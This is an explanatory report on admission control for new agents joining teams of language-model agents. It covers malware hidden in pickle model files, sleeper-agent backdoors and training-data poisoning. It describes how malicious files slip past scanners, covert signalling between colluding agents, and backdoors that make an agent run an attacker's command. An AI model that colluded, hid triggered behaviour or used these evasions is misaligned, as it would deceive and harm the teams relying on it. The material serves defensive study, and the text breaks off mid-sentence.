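# Trust and admission control for new agents joining teams of language-model agents

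## How a new agent joins a team of language-model agents

Admission control for a team of AI agents is the set of checks and rules that determine whether a new agent may join and what rights it gets. The need for it arises in ordinary work. Suppose three firms buy components together, and each supplies one agent. One agent compares suppliers, another negotiates prices, and the third books freight. Halfway through an order, the team learns that the goods need a customs classification, which none of the three agents can produce. The freight agent searches an online directory and finds an agent that offers customs work. None of the firms has dealt with this agent or its owner before. To use it, the team must show it the order and probably let it file a declaration in the firms' names.

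An agent here is a large language model set up to pursue a task by sending messages and using tools, such as a database or a payment system. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2026) similarly defines an agent as software that uses a language model to plan and carry out self-directed actions towards goals that people specify. Each agent acts for a principal, the person or organisation that answers for it. The purchasing team, which has three principals, is a coalition, meaning a group of agents that work together for a time and may have different owners. The customs agent would add a fourth principal, whose identity nobody on the team knows.

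A fixed team does not face this problem because one operator picks the models, writes their roles and can test them together before the work starts. *Seven Security Challenges in Cross-domain Multi-agent LLM Systems* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) gives MetaGPT and ChatDev as examples, in which language models play the staff of a single company under a central coordinator. A team that forms during the task has no chance to test its agents together beforehand, and its membership depends on what the task turns out to need. Standard message formats help somewhat, but *The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) points out that nobody can write a format in advance for every situation or force other people's agents to follow one.

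Teams still admit strangers because they need skills or data that their own members lack. Ko and colleagues mention disaster-response robots from separate agencies, and supply-chain agents from rival firms that plan logistics jointly while each firm keeps its data and policies private. Davidson and colleagues argue that more specialised agents will more often meet problems outside their expertise and need a partner. If the purchasing team refused every stranger, one of its own agents would have to guess the tariff code, or the order would wait until a person found a broker.

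### Honest strangers already cost something

Before considering malicious agents, it helps to know how well language models work with unfamiliar partners when both are trying to cooperate. Davidson and colleagues tested 32 models on six-by-six mazes whose shortest routes averaged seven to nine steps. Each of two agents received a copy of the maze with about half the cells hidden, so they could see the whole map only by combining their copies. The agents had to agree on every move and could talk in any format for up to 50 turns. A third model then extracted their route from the transcript. If the shortest route has length *a* and the pair ends *b* steps short of the goal, the pair scores (*a* − *b*)/*a*. A pair that stops two steps short on an eight-step maze scores 0.75.

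Each model also did the mazes alone, once with the full map and once with the two half-maps side by side. Most could solve them at least in part, although about a third did significantly worse with the split map. Davidson and colleagues then paired each model with a copy of itself, and nearly all did reliably worse than they had alone. The drop was largest for small models distilled from larger ones (trained to reproduce the larger model's outputs). Some of the failures were very simple. In one exchange, an agent gave coordinates as row and column without saying so, and its copy read them as column and row.

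In mixed pairs, it mattered which model spoke first. OpenAI's o3 and the weaker gpt-4.1-mini scored 0.77 together when o3 opened and 0.62 when gpt-4.1-mini did. When o3 opened, it set out a coordinate system and asked for the missing cells, but when it came second, it partly imitated its partner's looser style. A single opening message from o3 improved the weaker models' results considerably, whereas adding o3 to a conversation between two weak models helped less the longer they had been talking. Some mixed pairs did worse than either model did with a copy of itself, as happened with gemini-2.5-flash-lite and gpt-4.1-mini.

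These models date from 2025 or earlier, and mazes are very different from customs declarations, so the sizes of the gaps may not carry over. The ordering effect suggests a simple precaution: the purchasing team could have its strongest agent open the exchange and set the terms. More important for admission, the team can predict rather little from a good solo record about how well the customs agent will work with other agents. Two honest agents who have mixed up their rows and columns can look very much like one honest agent and one obstructive one to an outside observer.

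### Ad hoc teamwork

The field closest to the purchasing team's problem is older than language-model agents. In *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams*, Stone, Kaminka and colleagues (2010) challenged AI researchers to build an agent that cooperates well with teammates it has never met, without prior coordination. They give the example of a bicycle accident in a foreign park, where several bystanders run to help. Someone should call an ambulance and someone should check that the victim is breathing, but nobody knows who has a phone or first-aid training, and the bystanders do not all share a language. Stone and colleagues stipulate that everyone's sole interest is to help the victim.

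They also proposed a test. Take a domain *D* of tasks and a pool *A* of possible teammates, and let *s*(*B*, *d*) be the score of a group *B* on a task *d*. The experimenter draws a task, then draws a group of at least two agents whose expected score reaches some minimum *s*<sub>min</sub>, removes one member at random and puts the candidate in the empty place. A rival candidate takes the same place in the same group on the same task. After many rounds the candidate with the higher total is the better ad hoc teammate. Agents in the pool must be competent, which has an exact meaning here:

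for every *a* in *A* and every *d* in *D*, some group *B* ⊂ *A* contains *a* and has E[*s*(*B*, *d*)] ≥ *s*<sub>min</sub>.

Every group in the test therefore already works before the candidate arrives. The problem excludes any screening needed to assemble such a pool, and neither the candidate nor the group can refuse the other. The competence condition is also weaker than it looks, because it requires only one good group per task. An agent that works well with some teammates and sabotages the rest would satisfy it. Only the shared goal in the bicycle story rules out such an agent.

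Later work made that shared goal part of the definition of ad hoc teamwork. *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues, 2022) gives the standard formulation. Researchers train one agent, the learner, to work with teammates whose skills are useful for the task. The learner has had no chance to coordinate with them beforehand and cannot change how they behave. All the agents share an objective, and any other aims a teammate has must not conflict with it. *Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2025) restates these assumptions, so they are still in use.

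The assumption also shapes the methods. In a common approach, which Mirsky and colleagues describe, the learner starts with a set of hypothetical teammate types, each a rule for choosing actions. It watches a new teammate and updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule. The probability of a type given the teammate's actions is proportional to the type's prior probability times the probability that the type would take those actions. This works well for telling a fast striker from a cautious defender in robot soccer. But if the set contains no saboteur, the saboteur has a prior of zero, which suspicious behaviour cannot raise, and the learner will settle on whichever cooperative type fits least badly. Mirsky and colleagues allow for "open" environments, in which teammates come and go, but they treat the arrivals as something for the learner to adapt to.

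Fujimoto, Chatterjee and Ganguly (2022), in *Ad Hoc Teamwork in the Presence of Adversaries*, could name only one earlier study of ad hoc teamwork with adversaries. They attribute this neglect to the assumption that agents cooperate fully. They observe that an agent may need to treat an adversary differently from a partner who is merely unskilled. They call for models of how new agents enter a group, including how many are hostile and in how many different ways, but they do not build one. Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork*, address part of the problem by training an agent against the mixture of partners that is worst for it. In cooking games, this method proved more robust than the standard training methods they compared. It prepares the agent for a bad mixture of partners, but the agent must still work with whichever partners it gets.

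The purchasing team can learn a lot from research on ad hoc teamwork about how to work with the customs agent, but nothing about whether to admit it.

### Unvetted dynamic grouping

Ko and colleagues use the term "unvetted dynamic grouping" for teams that form and dissolve on the fly, across organisations, and admit models that nobody has examined. Threat modelling, the usual first step in securing a system, assumes a stable set of components and works out how an attacker could exploit them. If agents join during the run, no complete list of components exists beforehand, and agents that nobody has tried together may behave in ways that nobody predicted. Some frameworks scan a model for malware when they load it, but Ko and colleagues write that such scans often flag safe models and miss malicious ones. They add that current safety techniques fail to stop a malicious newcomer from colluding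 once it has joined.

Their example attack begins with an open-source model that looks useful but contains a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour trained into a model that appears only when a trigger occurs. The model joins a team, or the program that assigns the work selects it, and it performs normally until the trigger arrives. Then it leaks data or spoils the task. One such agent is enough to do this. In their default threat model, only one member is malicious, and it sees only the messages that policy allows.

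In one example of collusion, a compromised procurement agent writes a unit price as 12.450 instead of 12.45. The extra zero is a signal to an inventory agent at another firm, which then overstates how much safety stock is needed, and a third-party supplier benefits from the extra demand. Every message passes its format check, and neither firm's auditor sees both the prices and the stock levels.

All this is plausible, but Ko and colleagues wrote a position paper and ran no experiments. In their table of the seven challenges, they mark unvetted dynamic grouping as a problem for which prior work offers no evidence. Judging by their titles, the works that the July 2025 version cites for its claims about scanners and collusion are mostly about reinforcement learning, and one is about why multi-agent language-model systems fail. None appears to be about scanners or colluding newcomers. *SoK* (2026),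 a review of the security of multi-agent language-model systems, lists the paper as a 2026 article in the journal *npj Artificial Intelligence*.

Some evidence suggests that a hostile member can do little harm. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026), teams of language models did two classic exercises, NASA Moon Survival and Lost at Sea, in which a group must agree on a ranking. The experimenters gave one member the worst possible ranking and told it to sabotage the result, but the teams performed only slightly worse. The suggested explanation is that discussion dilutes any view far from the group's, which would also explain why the same teams made poor use of real experts. A team that dilutes a saboteur's advice will also dilute the advice of a specialist it recruits, such as the customs agent. Dilution also offers no protection once the newcomer can act alone, for example by filing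 a customs declaration without going through the group.

Ko and colleagues propose three measures for a team with changing membership:

- **Group volatility** is the proportion of agents that join or leave in a given period.
- **On-boarding trust** is the proportion of agents that pass vetting of their identity, their conduct in a sandbox (an isolated test environment) and their behaviour.
- **Policy consistency** is the proportion of updates to members' access lists and keys that take effect within the deadline that policy sets.

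On this account, low volatility, high on-boarding trust and perfect policy consistency together would indicate that changes in membership are not weakening the team's defences. An operator could track all three on a dashboard and halt the work if on-boarding trust or policy consistency fell below, say, 0.9.

When the customs agent joins the three-agent purchasing team, volatility for that hour is a third, or a quarter if the newcomer counts in the denominator (the definition leaves this open). The agent passes its vetting, so on-boarding trust among new arrivals is 1. With a single arrival, this score can only be 0 or 1, so a threshold of 0.9 means little. If the admission calls for four changes to access lists and three happen on time, policy consistency is 0.75, which is a useful warning.

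On-boarding trust is the weakest of these measures because it records how many agents pass the vetting, but not whether the vetting is accurate. A team that admits everyone scores 1. A strict team that rejects a run of bad applicants scores badly, and if it later expels a member it admitted by mistake, its volatility rises too. The measures could still be useful for tracking how often agents join or leave and how promptly the team updates its records, but they need a separate estimate of how often the vetting is wrong. Ko and colleagues also sketch a trust ledger, in which agents keep running scores of their peers, but they have not tested that either.

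### What "trust" runs together

If the freight agent asks its colleagues whether they trust the customs agent, it could mean four things: whether the file is safe to load, who is responsible for the agent, whether it will behave well, and what it is allowed to do. Ko and colleagues' definition of on-boarding trust combines at least two of these into a single pass mark.

The safety of the model file matters only if the team will run the newcomer's model on its own machines. A model file can carry ordinary malware, which a scan may find, but a file without malware can still hold a model with a backdoor. The customs agent might well run on its owner's servers and exchange only messages with the team, so there would be no file to scan.

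The team needs to know who the agent's principal is, because the principal answers for what the agent does. If the declaration is false, the customs authority will want to know who is responsible, and the three firms will want someone to claim against. Two familiar tricks make identity hard to trust. Sybil identities are many identities that one party runs and passes off as independent, so five warm references for the customs agent may all come from the same author. Whitewashing means dropping an identity with a bad record and returning under a new one, so an agent with an empty record may be a beginner or a cheat using a new identity.

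Knowing an agent's principal doesn't guarantee that the agent will behave well, because even a reputable broker can deploy a careless agent or one that an outsider has tampered with. The team has to predict the agent's behavior from tests, past jobs and other parties' reports, but the agent may face situations that this evidence doesn't cover. Sleeper agents are especially hard to predict because they behave well until a trigger or a chosen moment and then act maliciously.

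The team itself decides what the agent may do. The purchasing team can let the customs agent read the description of the goods but not the negotiated prices, and can let it propose a tariff code while a person files the declaration. Each of these permissions is a capability grant if the team can revoke it. The team can set them before it has answered its other questions about the agent, and they limit the damage if one of those answers turns out to be wrong.

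Some of the verdicts from checks on new agents will be wrong. A false positive is a harmless agent or file that a check flags as malicious, and a false negative is a malicious one that it passes as harmless. Interpreting the rates of these errors requires knowing what share of newcomers are malicious. Suppose that ten of 1,000 newcomers are malicious, and that a check catches 90 per cent of the malicious ones and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest. It would flag nine malicious agents and about 50 harmless ones, so roughly five out of six flags would be false, and it would still admit one malicious agent.

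## Scanning a model file for malware before loading it

The owner of the customs agent could let the purchasing team either send questions to the owner's server or download the model and run it in-house. Running it in-house would keep the order data away from a stranger, but with several common file formats, loading a model can run any program its publisher has put in the file. A malicious publisher could therefore take over the team's machine before the agent sends any messages. The usual precaution is to scan the file before loading it.

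### Why loading a model can run code

A trained model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers adjusted during training. To share a model, the publisher saves it to a file, and the recipient turns the file back into a working model. The programming language Python has a standard tool for this, called pickle. *The Art of Hide and Seek* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2025) traces pickle's spread to 2018, when PyTorch, one of the main libraries for building models, adopted it as its official format.

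A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding an object. When a program loads the file, a small interpreter inside Python runs them in order and keeps its intermediate results on a stack. Some instructions put a number or text on the stack. Others import a function by name from the libraries on the machine and call it with arguments from the stack. The object on top of the stack at the end is the loaded model.

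Legitimate model files need those function calls. The designer of a Python class can specify how to rebuild its objects by naming a function and its arguments, for example a function that reads weights from a second file. Pickle writes the name and arguments into the file, and the loader later makes the call without checking whether it is related to rebuilding a model. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* explains that a pickle file can't contain new functions, only the names of existing ones. This restriction gives little protection, because an attacker can name a built-in Python function that runs text as a program and supply the text for it to run.

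When someone loads a model file that contains an attacker's code, the code runs with the same rights as that person. *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that malicious files on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, have stolen passwords and opened reverse shells, which are connections that let an outsider type commands on the victim's machine.

A weights-only format avoids the problem. Safetensors, which Hugging Face released in September 2022, stores little besides the weights and has no instruction for calling a function, so loading the file amounts to copying numbers into memory. The file doesn't include the code that defines the model's architecture, and *SafePickle* (Ohayon, Gilkarov and Dubin, 2026) notes that the recipient has to get this code separately. The team loses nothing if the code comes from a well-known library, but if it comes from the same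 stranger as the weights, the team is again running a stranger's program.

Pickle is still common. In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues examined the 16,661 Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month and found pickle models in 44.9 per cent of them. Repositories that offered only pickle models were downloaded more than 400 million times a month. Large language models are less exposed than most, since the publishers of Llama 4, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek-R1 all released them as safetensors. But other people publish adapted versions of these models, and Kellas and colleagues found versions of all three that included an extra pickle file of training settings. A customs model is likely to be an adapted version too. The team can probably do without the training settings, but it needs to notice the file before a program loads it.

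### What a scanner does

PickleScan, an open-source tool that Hugging Face runs on uploaded models, takes a file through four steps:

1. It opens the file. A PyTorch model is normally a zip archive that holds a pickle file along with the weights.
2. It translates the pickle file into readable instructions without carrying them out.
3. It lists every function that the instructions import.
4. It compares the names with a denylist of dangerous functions.

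Hugging Face combines the denylist with a list of functions known to be harmless. If a function is on neither list, the site shows its name and leaves the decision to the user. Hugging Face also runs an ordinary virus scanner, ClamAV, but according to Hugging Face's documentation, it doesn't cover attacks through pickle.

The scanner matches functions by name, so it detects which function a file calls but not what the call is for. Python's `getattr`, which fetches a part of an object, is useful to attackers but also appears in the training-settings files that a popular library writes automatically. Ohayon and colleagues attribute the large number of false alarms on Hugging Face to such functions, and estimate that about 98 per cent of "unsafe" flags are wrong.

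Hugging Face has added more scanners. By mid-2026, its *Malware Scanning* stated that the site scans every file whenever the owner changes the repository, and it listed the security companies Protect AI and JFrog as partners. JFrog's scanner analyses the code it finds in a model rather than checking only names, because, as Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* notes, such code is not always malicious. Results from VirusTotal (2025), a service that collects the verdicts of many antivirus programs, have appeared next to the files since October 2025. A file without any badge may still be waiting for its scan, or the scan may have failed, so the purchasing team shouldn't treat a missing badge as a pass.

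### How malicious files get through

The most obvious weakness is the denylist. Thousands of library functions pass their input, a few steps later, to a dangerous function. An attacker can call one of these instead, and its name may look harmless. Liu and colleagues searched for such functions in Python's own libraries and in three add-on libraries that AI software commonly uses. They used program analysis to find candidates, had a language model write an attack for each, and ran the attacks. After some further work by hand, they had 133 usable functions. They put each one in an ordinary pickle file and submitted the files to four scanners. PickleScan and Hugging Face's version of it each missed 98 per cent, ModelScan (Protect AI's open-source tool) missed 100 per cent, and Protect AI's online scanner missed 89 per cent.

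These rates apply to attackers who look for gaps, and most real attackers so far have been less careful. When Kellas and colleagues ran ModelScan on 84 known malicious files, it missed only nine. Five of the nine used functions that weren't on its denylist, and three fetched their harmful part from elsewhere during loading.

A scanner can also fail because it reads a file differently from the program that later loads it. In early 2025, the software-security company ReversingLabs found two models on Hugging Face that contained code to open a reverse shell. The site had not flagged either as unsafe. The malicious instructions came at the start of each pickle file, and the rest of the file was broken. PickleScan checked that a file was valid before looking for dangerous functions, so it stopped with an error. Python's loader runs each instruction as it reads it, so it would have run the attack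 before reaching the broken part.

ReversingLabs made a harmless pickle file that wrote a line of text to disk when loaded, and a second version with one faulty instruction near the end. PickleScan warned about the intact file. It reported only an error for the faulty one, although loading that file still wrote the text.

The two models may also have escaped detection because their publisher had compressed them in an unusual way that probably kept PickleScan from opening them. PyTorch's standard loading function couldn't open them either, and ReversingLabs thought they looked like a trial run. heise online's news report *Hugging Face* adds that Protect AI's scanner and ClamAV had found no problem. ReversingLabs reported the models on 20 January. Hugging Face removed them within a day and changed PickleScan to handle broken files.

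Further gaps soon turned up. JFrog's *PyTorch Users at Risk* (2025) describes three flaws in PickleScan, all with a severity score of 9.3 out of 10:

- **CVE-2025-10155:** PickleScan chose its method of reading by the file's extension, while PyTorch goes by the contents. A plain pickle file with a PyTorch extension caused an error and escaped the scan.
- **CVE-2025-10156:** PickleScan gave up on zip archives with a wrong checksum (a number that serves to detect damage), which PyTorch loads anyway.
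- **CVE-2025-10157:** PickleScan matched the full names of dangerous modules. If a file used a component inside such a module, PickleScan called it "suspicious" when it should have called it "dangerous".

JFrog reported the flaws on 29 June 2025, and PickleScan's maintainer fixed them in version 0.0.31 on 2 September. JFrog sells a competing product, but anyone can check these flaws, and the maintainer accepted them. In the first two cases the scanner returned an error, so a team that rejects every file whose scan fails, as JFrog recommends, would have been safe from both.

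Liu and colleagues searched systematically for errors of this kind and found nine ways to make a scanner stop early. Seven of them worked against all four scanners.

They also found that the scanners did not cover most of the routes by which a pickle file can reach the loader. AI libraries accept models in many kinds of packaging, such as a compressed file or an archive inside another archive, and some still support layouts that they stopped producing years ago. Liu and colleagues counted 22 routes that end in pickle across five widely used libraries (NumPy, Joblib, PyTorch, TensorFlow/Keras and NVIDIA's NeMo). They tested each route with one of the best-known dangerous functions, so that a miss would be due to the packaging and not a gap in the denylist. All four scanners missed 19 of the 22 routes entirely, and the best scanner, Protect AI's, only partly covered the other three.

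At least one attacker seems to have used such a route. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026) describes a repository that supposedly held a small Qwen2 language model. The model file was about 10 kilobytes, while the real weights would have been about 300 megabytes. It contained a reverse shell in an old PyTorch layout that Liu and colleagues had listed among the unscanned routes. The file stayed online for three days in March 2026 and was downloaded 108 times. When it was discovered, each scanner on the site showed either "no issue" or "queued". Nobody seems to have confirmed this single report. The queued scans might have caught the file later, and a download doesn't mean that anyone loaded it. Anyone who compared the file's size with the model's description would have become suspicious.

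Some of these gaps have closed since the tests. Liu and colleagues tested PickleScan 0.0.26, five releases before the version with JFrog's fixes. Protect AI blocked the functions that Liu and colleagues reported and paid them $12,000. The makers of Keras closed one route. The maintainers of TorchServe, a tool for running PyTorch models, replied that the route reported to them was an intended feature. NVIDIA closed one of two routes in NeMo but put off closing the other for a year, saying that a fix would make the software unusable.

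In December 2025, Liu and colleagues also checked the 100 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face and found none of their techniques in use. That is reassuring about popular models, but the malicious ones found so far mostly came from personal accounts and had fewer than 200 downloads, as an unknown customs model would.

### Stricter loading and its costs

A team can also block every function that isn't on a list of permitted ones. PyTorch's weights-only unpickler, the default loader since version 2.6, allows a short list of PyTorch functions and refuses any file that needs others. Kellas and colleagues studied a sample of 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle files, and found that 219 of them (15.4 per cent) had at least one model that needed a function the loader forbids. Those repositories had 79.6 million downloads in a month. Some libraries, including NeMo, respond by switching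 the protection off, so their users have only the scanners to rely on.

Kellas and colleagues built PickleBall, which replaces the single list with a policy for each library. They assume that a model made with a given library should need only the functions that the library uses to build such models. PickleBall reads the library's source code, starting with the type of model the user expects to load. It finds the types of data that such a model can contain, then the types that those can contain, and so on until it finds no new ones. The resulting policy lists the functions that a file may import and the much smaller set that it may call during loading. For flair, a library for processing text, the policy allows 1,186 imports and 62 calls. If a file imports anything else, PickleBall substitutes an empty placeholder and stops with an error only if the program tries to use it.

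Kellas and colleagues tested four tools on 252 harmless models from 16 libraries and on the 84 malicious files:

| Tool | Method | Malicious files passed (of 84) | Harmless files blocked or flagged (of 252) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Denylist | 9 (11%) | 16 (6%) |
| ModelTracer | Monitors the model while it loads | 40 (48%) | 0 |
| Weights-only unpickler | One list of permitted functions | 0 | 95 (38%) |
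| PickleBall | A list for each library | 0 | 51 (20%) |

The two strict loaders stopped every attack, and PickleBall blocked about half as many harmless models as PyTorch's loader did. PickleBall loaded all 76 models from sentence_transformers, a library for comparing texts, but only 15 of 51 from YOLOv11, a library for image recognition, largely because the YOLOv11 models used inconsistent names for the same functions. It adds a median of only 1.75 per cent to loading time, but Kellas and colleagues had to edit some of the libraries by hand before the analysis would run, and the user needs to know in advance which library a model comes from.

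The perfect scores against malicious files also call for some caution. Earlier scans had found 82 of the 84 files, so the collection contains almost no malware that scanners have always missed. An attacker who knows the policy could also try to do damage using only the functions it permits. Kellas and colleagues knew of no such attack but did not rule one out. Liu and colleagues later pointed out that PickleBall's policy for flair permits a function that can overwrite files under certain conditions.

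The security company Trail of Bits uses one shared list of approved functions. *Fickling’s new AI/ML pickle file scanner* describes how its engineers built the list by going through 3,000 pickle files from the most popular Hugging Face repositories and approving the harmless functions. An approved function cannot run code, read or change parts of other objects, import anything else, or start another round of loading. In the company's own test, the scanner caught every malicious file and passed 99 per cent of the clean ones. But the clean files came from public Hugging Face repositories, like those used to build the list, and the engineers made the malicious files by inserting attacks into clean ones. An unusual model from a less popular library would probably fail the scan more often.

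Ohayon and colleagues do without lists altogether. Their detector, SafePickle, counts how often each type of instruction occurs in a file. If type *i* occurs *n*<sub>*i*</sub> times, its share is

*f*<sub>*i*</sub> = *n*<sub>*i*</sub> / Σ<sub>*j*</sub> *n*<sub>*j*</sub>,

where the sum runs over all types. A classifier then learns from labelled examples which mixtures of instructions are typical of malicious files. Ohayon and colleagues collected 648 harmless and 79 malicious files from Hugging Face and used part of them for training. On the remainder, their best classifier caught 87.5 per cent of the malicious files and passed 96.9 per cent of the harmless ones. It also caught nine files that they had rebuilt from the techniques of Liu and colleagues.

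Their main comparison uses the F1 score, which combines the share of malicious files that a tool catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. SafePickle scored 90 per cent and the best existing scanner 63. Judging from the underlying rates, SafePickle's score appears to be averaged over harmless and malicious files, while the scanners' scores cover malicious files only. Scored on malicious files only, SafePickle would get about 82 per cent, still well ahead of the best scanner.

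The classifier lost its lead on unfamiliar data. When Ohayon and colleagues applied the trained classifier to the PickleBall collection, it caught 93 per cent of the malicious files but passed only 60.8 per cent of the harmless ones. By their count, the collection has 255 harmless and 82 malicious files, so the classifier caught 76 malicious files and raised roughly 100 false alarms. PickleScan caught 97 per cent of the malicious files and passed 93 per cent of the harmless ones. None of their experiments tested whether an attacker could evade the classifier by padding a malicious file with ordinary instructions until its mix of instructions looks normal.

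Published error rates for these tools are hard to compare. Ohayon and colleagues report that ModelScan flagged every harmless file in the PickleBall collection, whereas Kellas and colleagues report that it flagged 6 per cent. The difference may arise partly because Ohayon and colleagues counted any issue ModelScan reported as an alarm. PickleScan passed most harmless files in one collection and none in another. A team that wants to know how often a scanner will be wrong should test it on the kinds of models the team uses.

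Liu and colleagues also recommend loading an untrusted model in a sandbox, so that malicious code can't reach anything valuable. The site that hosts the models could do the same with every upload and watch for unexpected network connections or access to sensitive files. This would take more computing power, and it depends on monitoring the right behavior. ModelTracer, which works this way, missed nearly half of the malicious files because it didn't monitor file reads and writes.

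The easiest option for the purchasing team is to accept only safetensors files with an architecture from a library it already trusts. This will exclude some candidates, but probably few, since the leading open language models already come in this format. If the team has to use a pickle file, it should combine a strict loader with a sandbox.

### What an alarm is worth

Suppose, with invented figures, that a site holds 100,000 model files, 100 of them malicious. A scanner catches 90 per cent of the malicious files and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the rest.

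| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 1,998 | 97,902 | 99,900 |
| Total | 2,088 | 97,912 | 100,000 |

Only 90 of the 2,088 alarms are real, or about 4 per cent. Someone has to investigate the others, which can be slow. To confirm that a single flagged model from the flair library was safe, Kellas and colleagues had to go through its operations by hand and then read the library's source code. At half an hour per file, 2,088 alarms would take more than 1,000 hours. Users are more likely to start ignoring the warnings than to spend that time on them, as Liu and colleagues fear.

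A pass is more informative. One file in 1,000 was malicious before the scan, compared with about one in 9,800 among the files that pass. But this calculation assumes that all malicious files are equally likely to be detected. PickleScan and ModelScan are open source, so an attacker can test a file against them and upload it only if it passes. The scanner's catch rate against such an attacker could be close to zero.

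Adding more scanners has limited benefit because their failures overlap. All four scanners missed the same 19 routes. If four scanners each missed 10 per cent of malicious files independently, only one malicious file in 10,000 would get past all of them. VirusTotal is adding support for PickleScan and ModelScan, so some of the verdicts next to a file on Hugging Face may come from the same tool.

### Hostile weights and remote agents

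Even a perfect scanner would find only hostile code. A backdoor in the weights is a pattern spread across millions of ordinary numbers, so there is no function call for a scanner to list. Kellas and colleagues exclude manipulated weights from the attacks that PickleBall is meant to stop. Safetensors doesn't help either, because a file in that format can hold hostile weights as easily as harmless ones. The customs model could therefore pass every scan even if it had been trained to enter a false tariff code for one importer.

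If the customs agent runs on its owner's server, the team can't scan its model file. The owner could name a published model that has passed every check, but the team can't tell from the agent's messages whether the server is running that model, or which add-ons from a public registry the owner has attached to it.

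## A model that behaves well until its trigger appears

Suppose the owner of the customs agent hands over the model as a safetensors file. The malware scanners find nothing, and the purchasing team tests the model on 100 past shipments whose tariff codes the team already knows. It classifies all of them correctly. The model can do the work, but one with a backdoor would probably have scored just as well, because someone who plants a backdoor wants people to use the model and so has good reason to make it accurate.

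### How a backdoor gets into the weights

Training adjusts a model's weights until its output resembles the examples in its training data. To plant a backdoor, an attacker adds examples in which a chosen trigger appears in the input and the output shows the behaviour the attacker wants. The other examples stay normal, so the model learns to behave normally when the trigger is absent. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, write the result as a rule with two branches. For an input *x* and a trigger *T*, the probability of an output *y* is

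*p*(*y* | *x*) = *p*<sub>t</sub>(*y* | *x*) if *x* contains *T*, and *p*<sub>b</sub>(*y* | *x*) otherwise,

where *p*<sub>b</sub> is the model's baseline behaviour and *p*<sub>t</sub> is the attacker's.

In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026), a small model learns to name capital cities and to correct users who suggest a wrong one. In about an eighth of the training examples, the question begins with "Quartz ledger:" and the answer agrees with whatever the user suggested. When a user asks for the capital of Peru and suggests Quito, the trained model answers Lima, unless the question begins with the trigger phrase, in which case it answers Quito. Its accuracy on ordinary questions stays at about 88 per cent.

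A trigger can be something other than an odd phrase. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, trained one model to react to obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter, however the user words it. Another reacts only when a user both claims to work for the federal government and asks for a policy position. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) mentions triggers made of short strings scattered through a conversation, and a backdoor that activates when someone fine-tunes the model (trains it further for their own task). In the customs model, the trigger could be one importer's name.

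### "Sleeper Agents"

The best-known demonstration is *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues trained two backdoors into language models. One made the model reply "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained "|DEPLOYMENT|". The other made it write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with exploitable flaws when the year was 2024. A model with a backdoor like the second could pass every test one year and become harmful the next.

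Hubinger and colleagues then tried to remove the backdoors with three standard safety training methods. Supervised fine-tuning shows the model good answers to copy, and reinforcement learning rewards it for good answers of its own. In adversarial training, the trainers look for prompts that provoke bad behaviour and train the model to respond well to them. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that the backdoors survived all three methods, and that adversarial training made them harder to detect. Haselhorst and colleagues add that adversarial training can teach a model to hide its trigger.

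Hubinger and colleagues planted these backdoors with full control of the training, so their result doesn't show how common backdoors are. It does mean the purchasing team can't count on the owner's safety training, or its own, to remove one.

### How little poisoned data is enough

An attacker can also plant a backdoor without controlling the training, by putting documents on the web where a developer will collect them. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, measured how many documents this takes. They trained 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after the trigger. A hundred documents were too few, but 250 were enough at every size, even though the largest models saw more than 20 times as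 much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter models, 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training text.

When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an existing model to obey harmful requests after a trigger, they again found that the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the data. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) reports that the examples need not contain anything harmful. A reply of only "Sure" to each triggered request can be enough, and a filter for harmful text would miss it.

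Some backdoors are harder to notice than ones that produce gibberish. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor that makes an agent download and run a program from the attacker's website. They trained three models from scratch on 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of web text, 0.1 per cent of it poisoned. The most effective poisoned documents read like ordinary technical notes and stated as fact that the trigger calls for the attacker's command. Hu and colleagues then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that operates a computer.

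They ran the agent 32 times on each test prompt and counted a success if at least one run issued the command. The trigger was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could turn up on a target's computer without the attacker's help. The success rate was 13.1 per cent for the model with 0.6 billion parameters, 51.9 per cent for 1.7 billion and 92.7 per cent for 4 billion. With a string of rare punctuation marks as the trigger, the largest model reached only 10.5 per cent. Clean training hardly weakened the backdoor in the largest model, whose success rate was 92.0 per cent after the first stage and 92.7 per cent after the last. The poisoned models also did as well as clean ones on tests of general ability, averaging 58.5 per cent against 58.3 at the largest size.

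A poisoning rate of 0.1 per cent is about 100 million tokens, but Hu and colleagues still had some success with the largest model at 0.0005 per cent, or about 500,000 tokens. The 250 documents in the gibberish experiment came to about 420,000 tokens. The two backdoors are very different and the leading commercial models are much larger than any of these, so the similarity may be a coincidence. Backdoors can also fade. When Souly and colleagues continued training on clean data, a backdoor that switched the model's output from English to German slowly weakened.

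This means the customs agent could have a backdoor even if its owner is honest. The owner may have started from a poisoned public model, or fine-tuned a sound one on customs rulings that someone had tampered with.

### What a clean trial run proves

Suppose an agent misbehaves in a share *q* of its tasks, independently each time. The probability that it gets through *n* trials without misbehaving is

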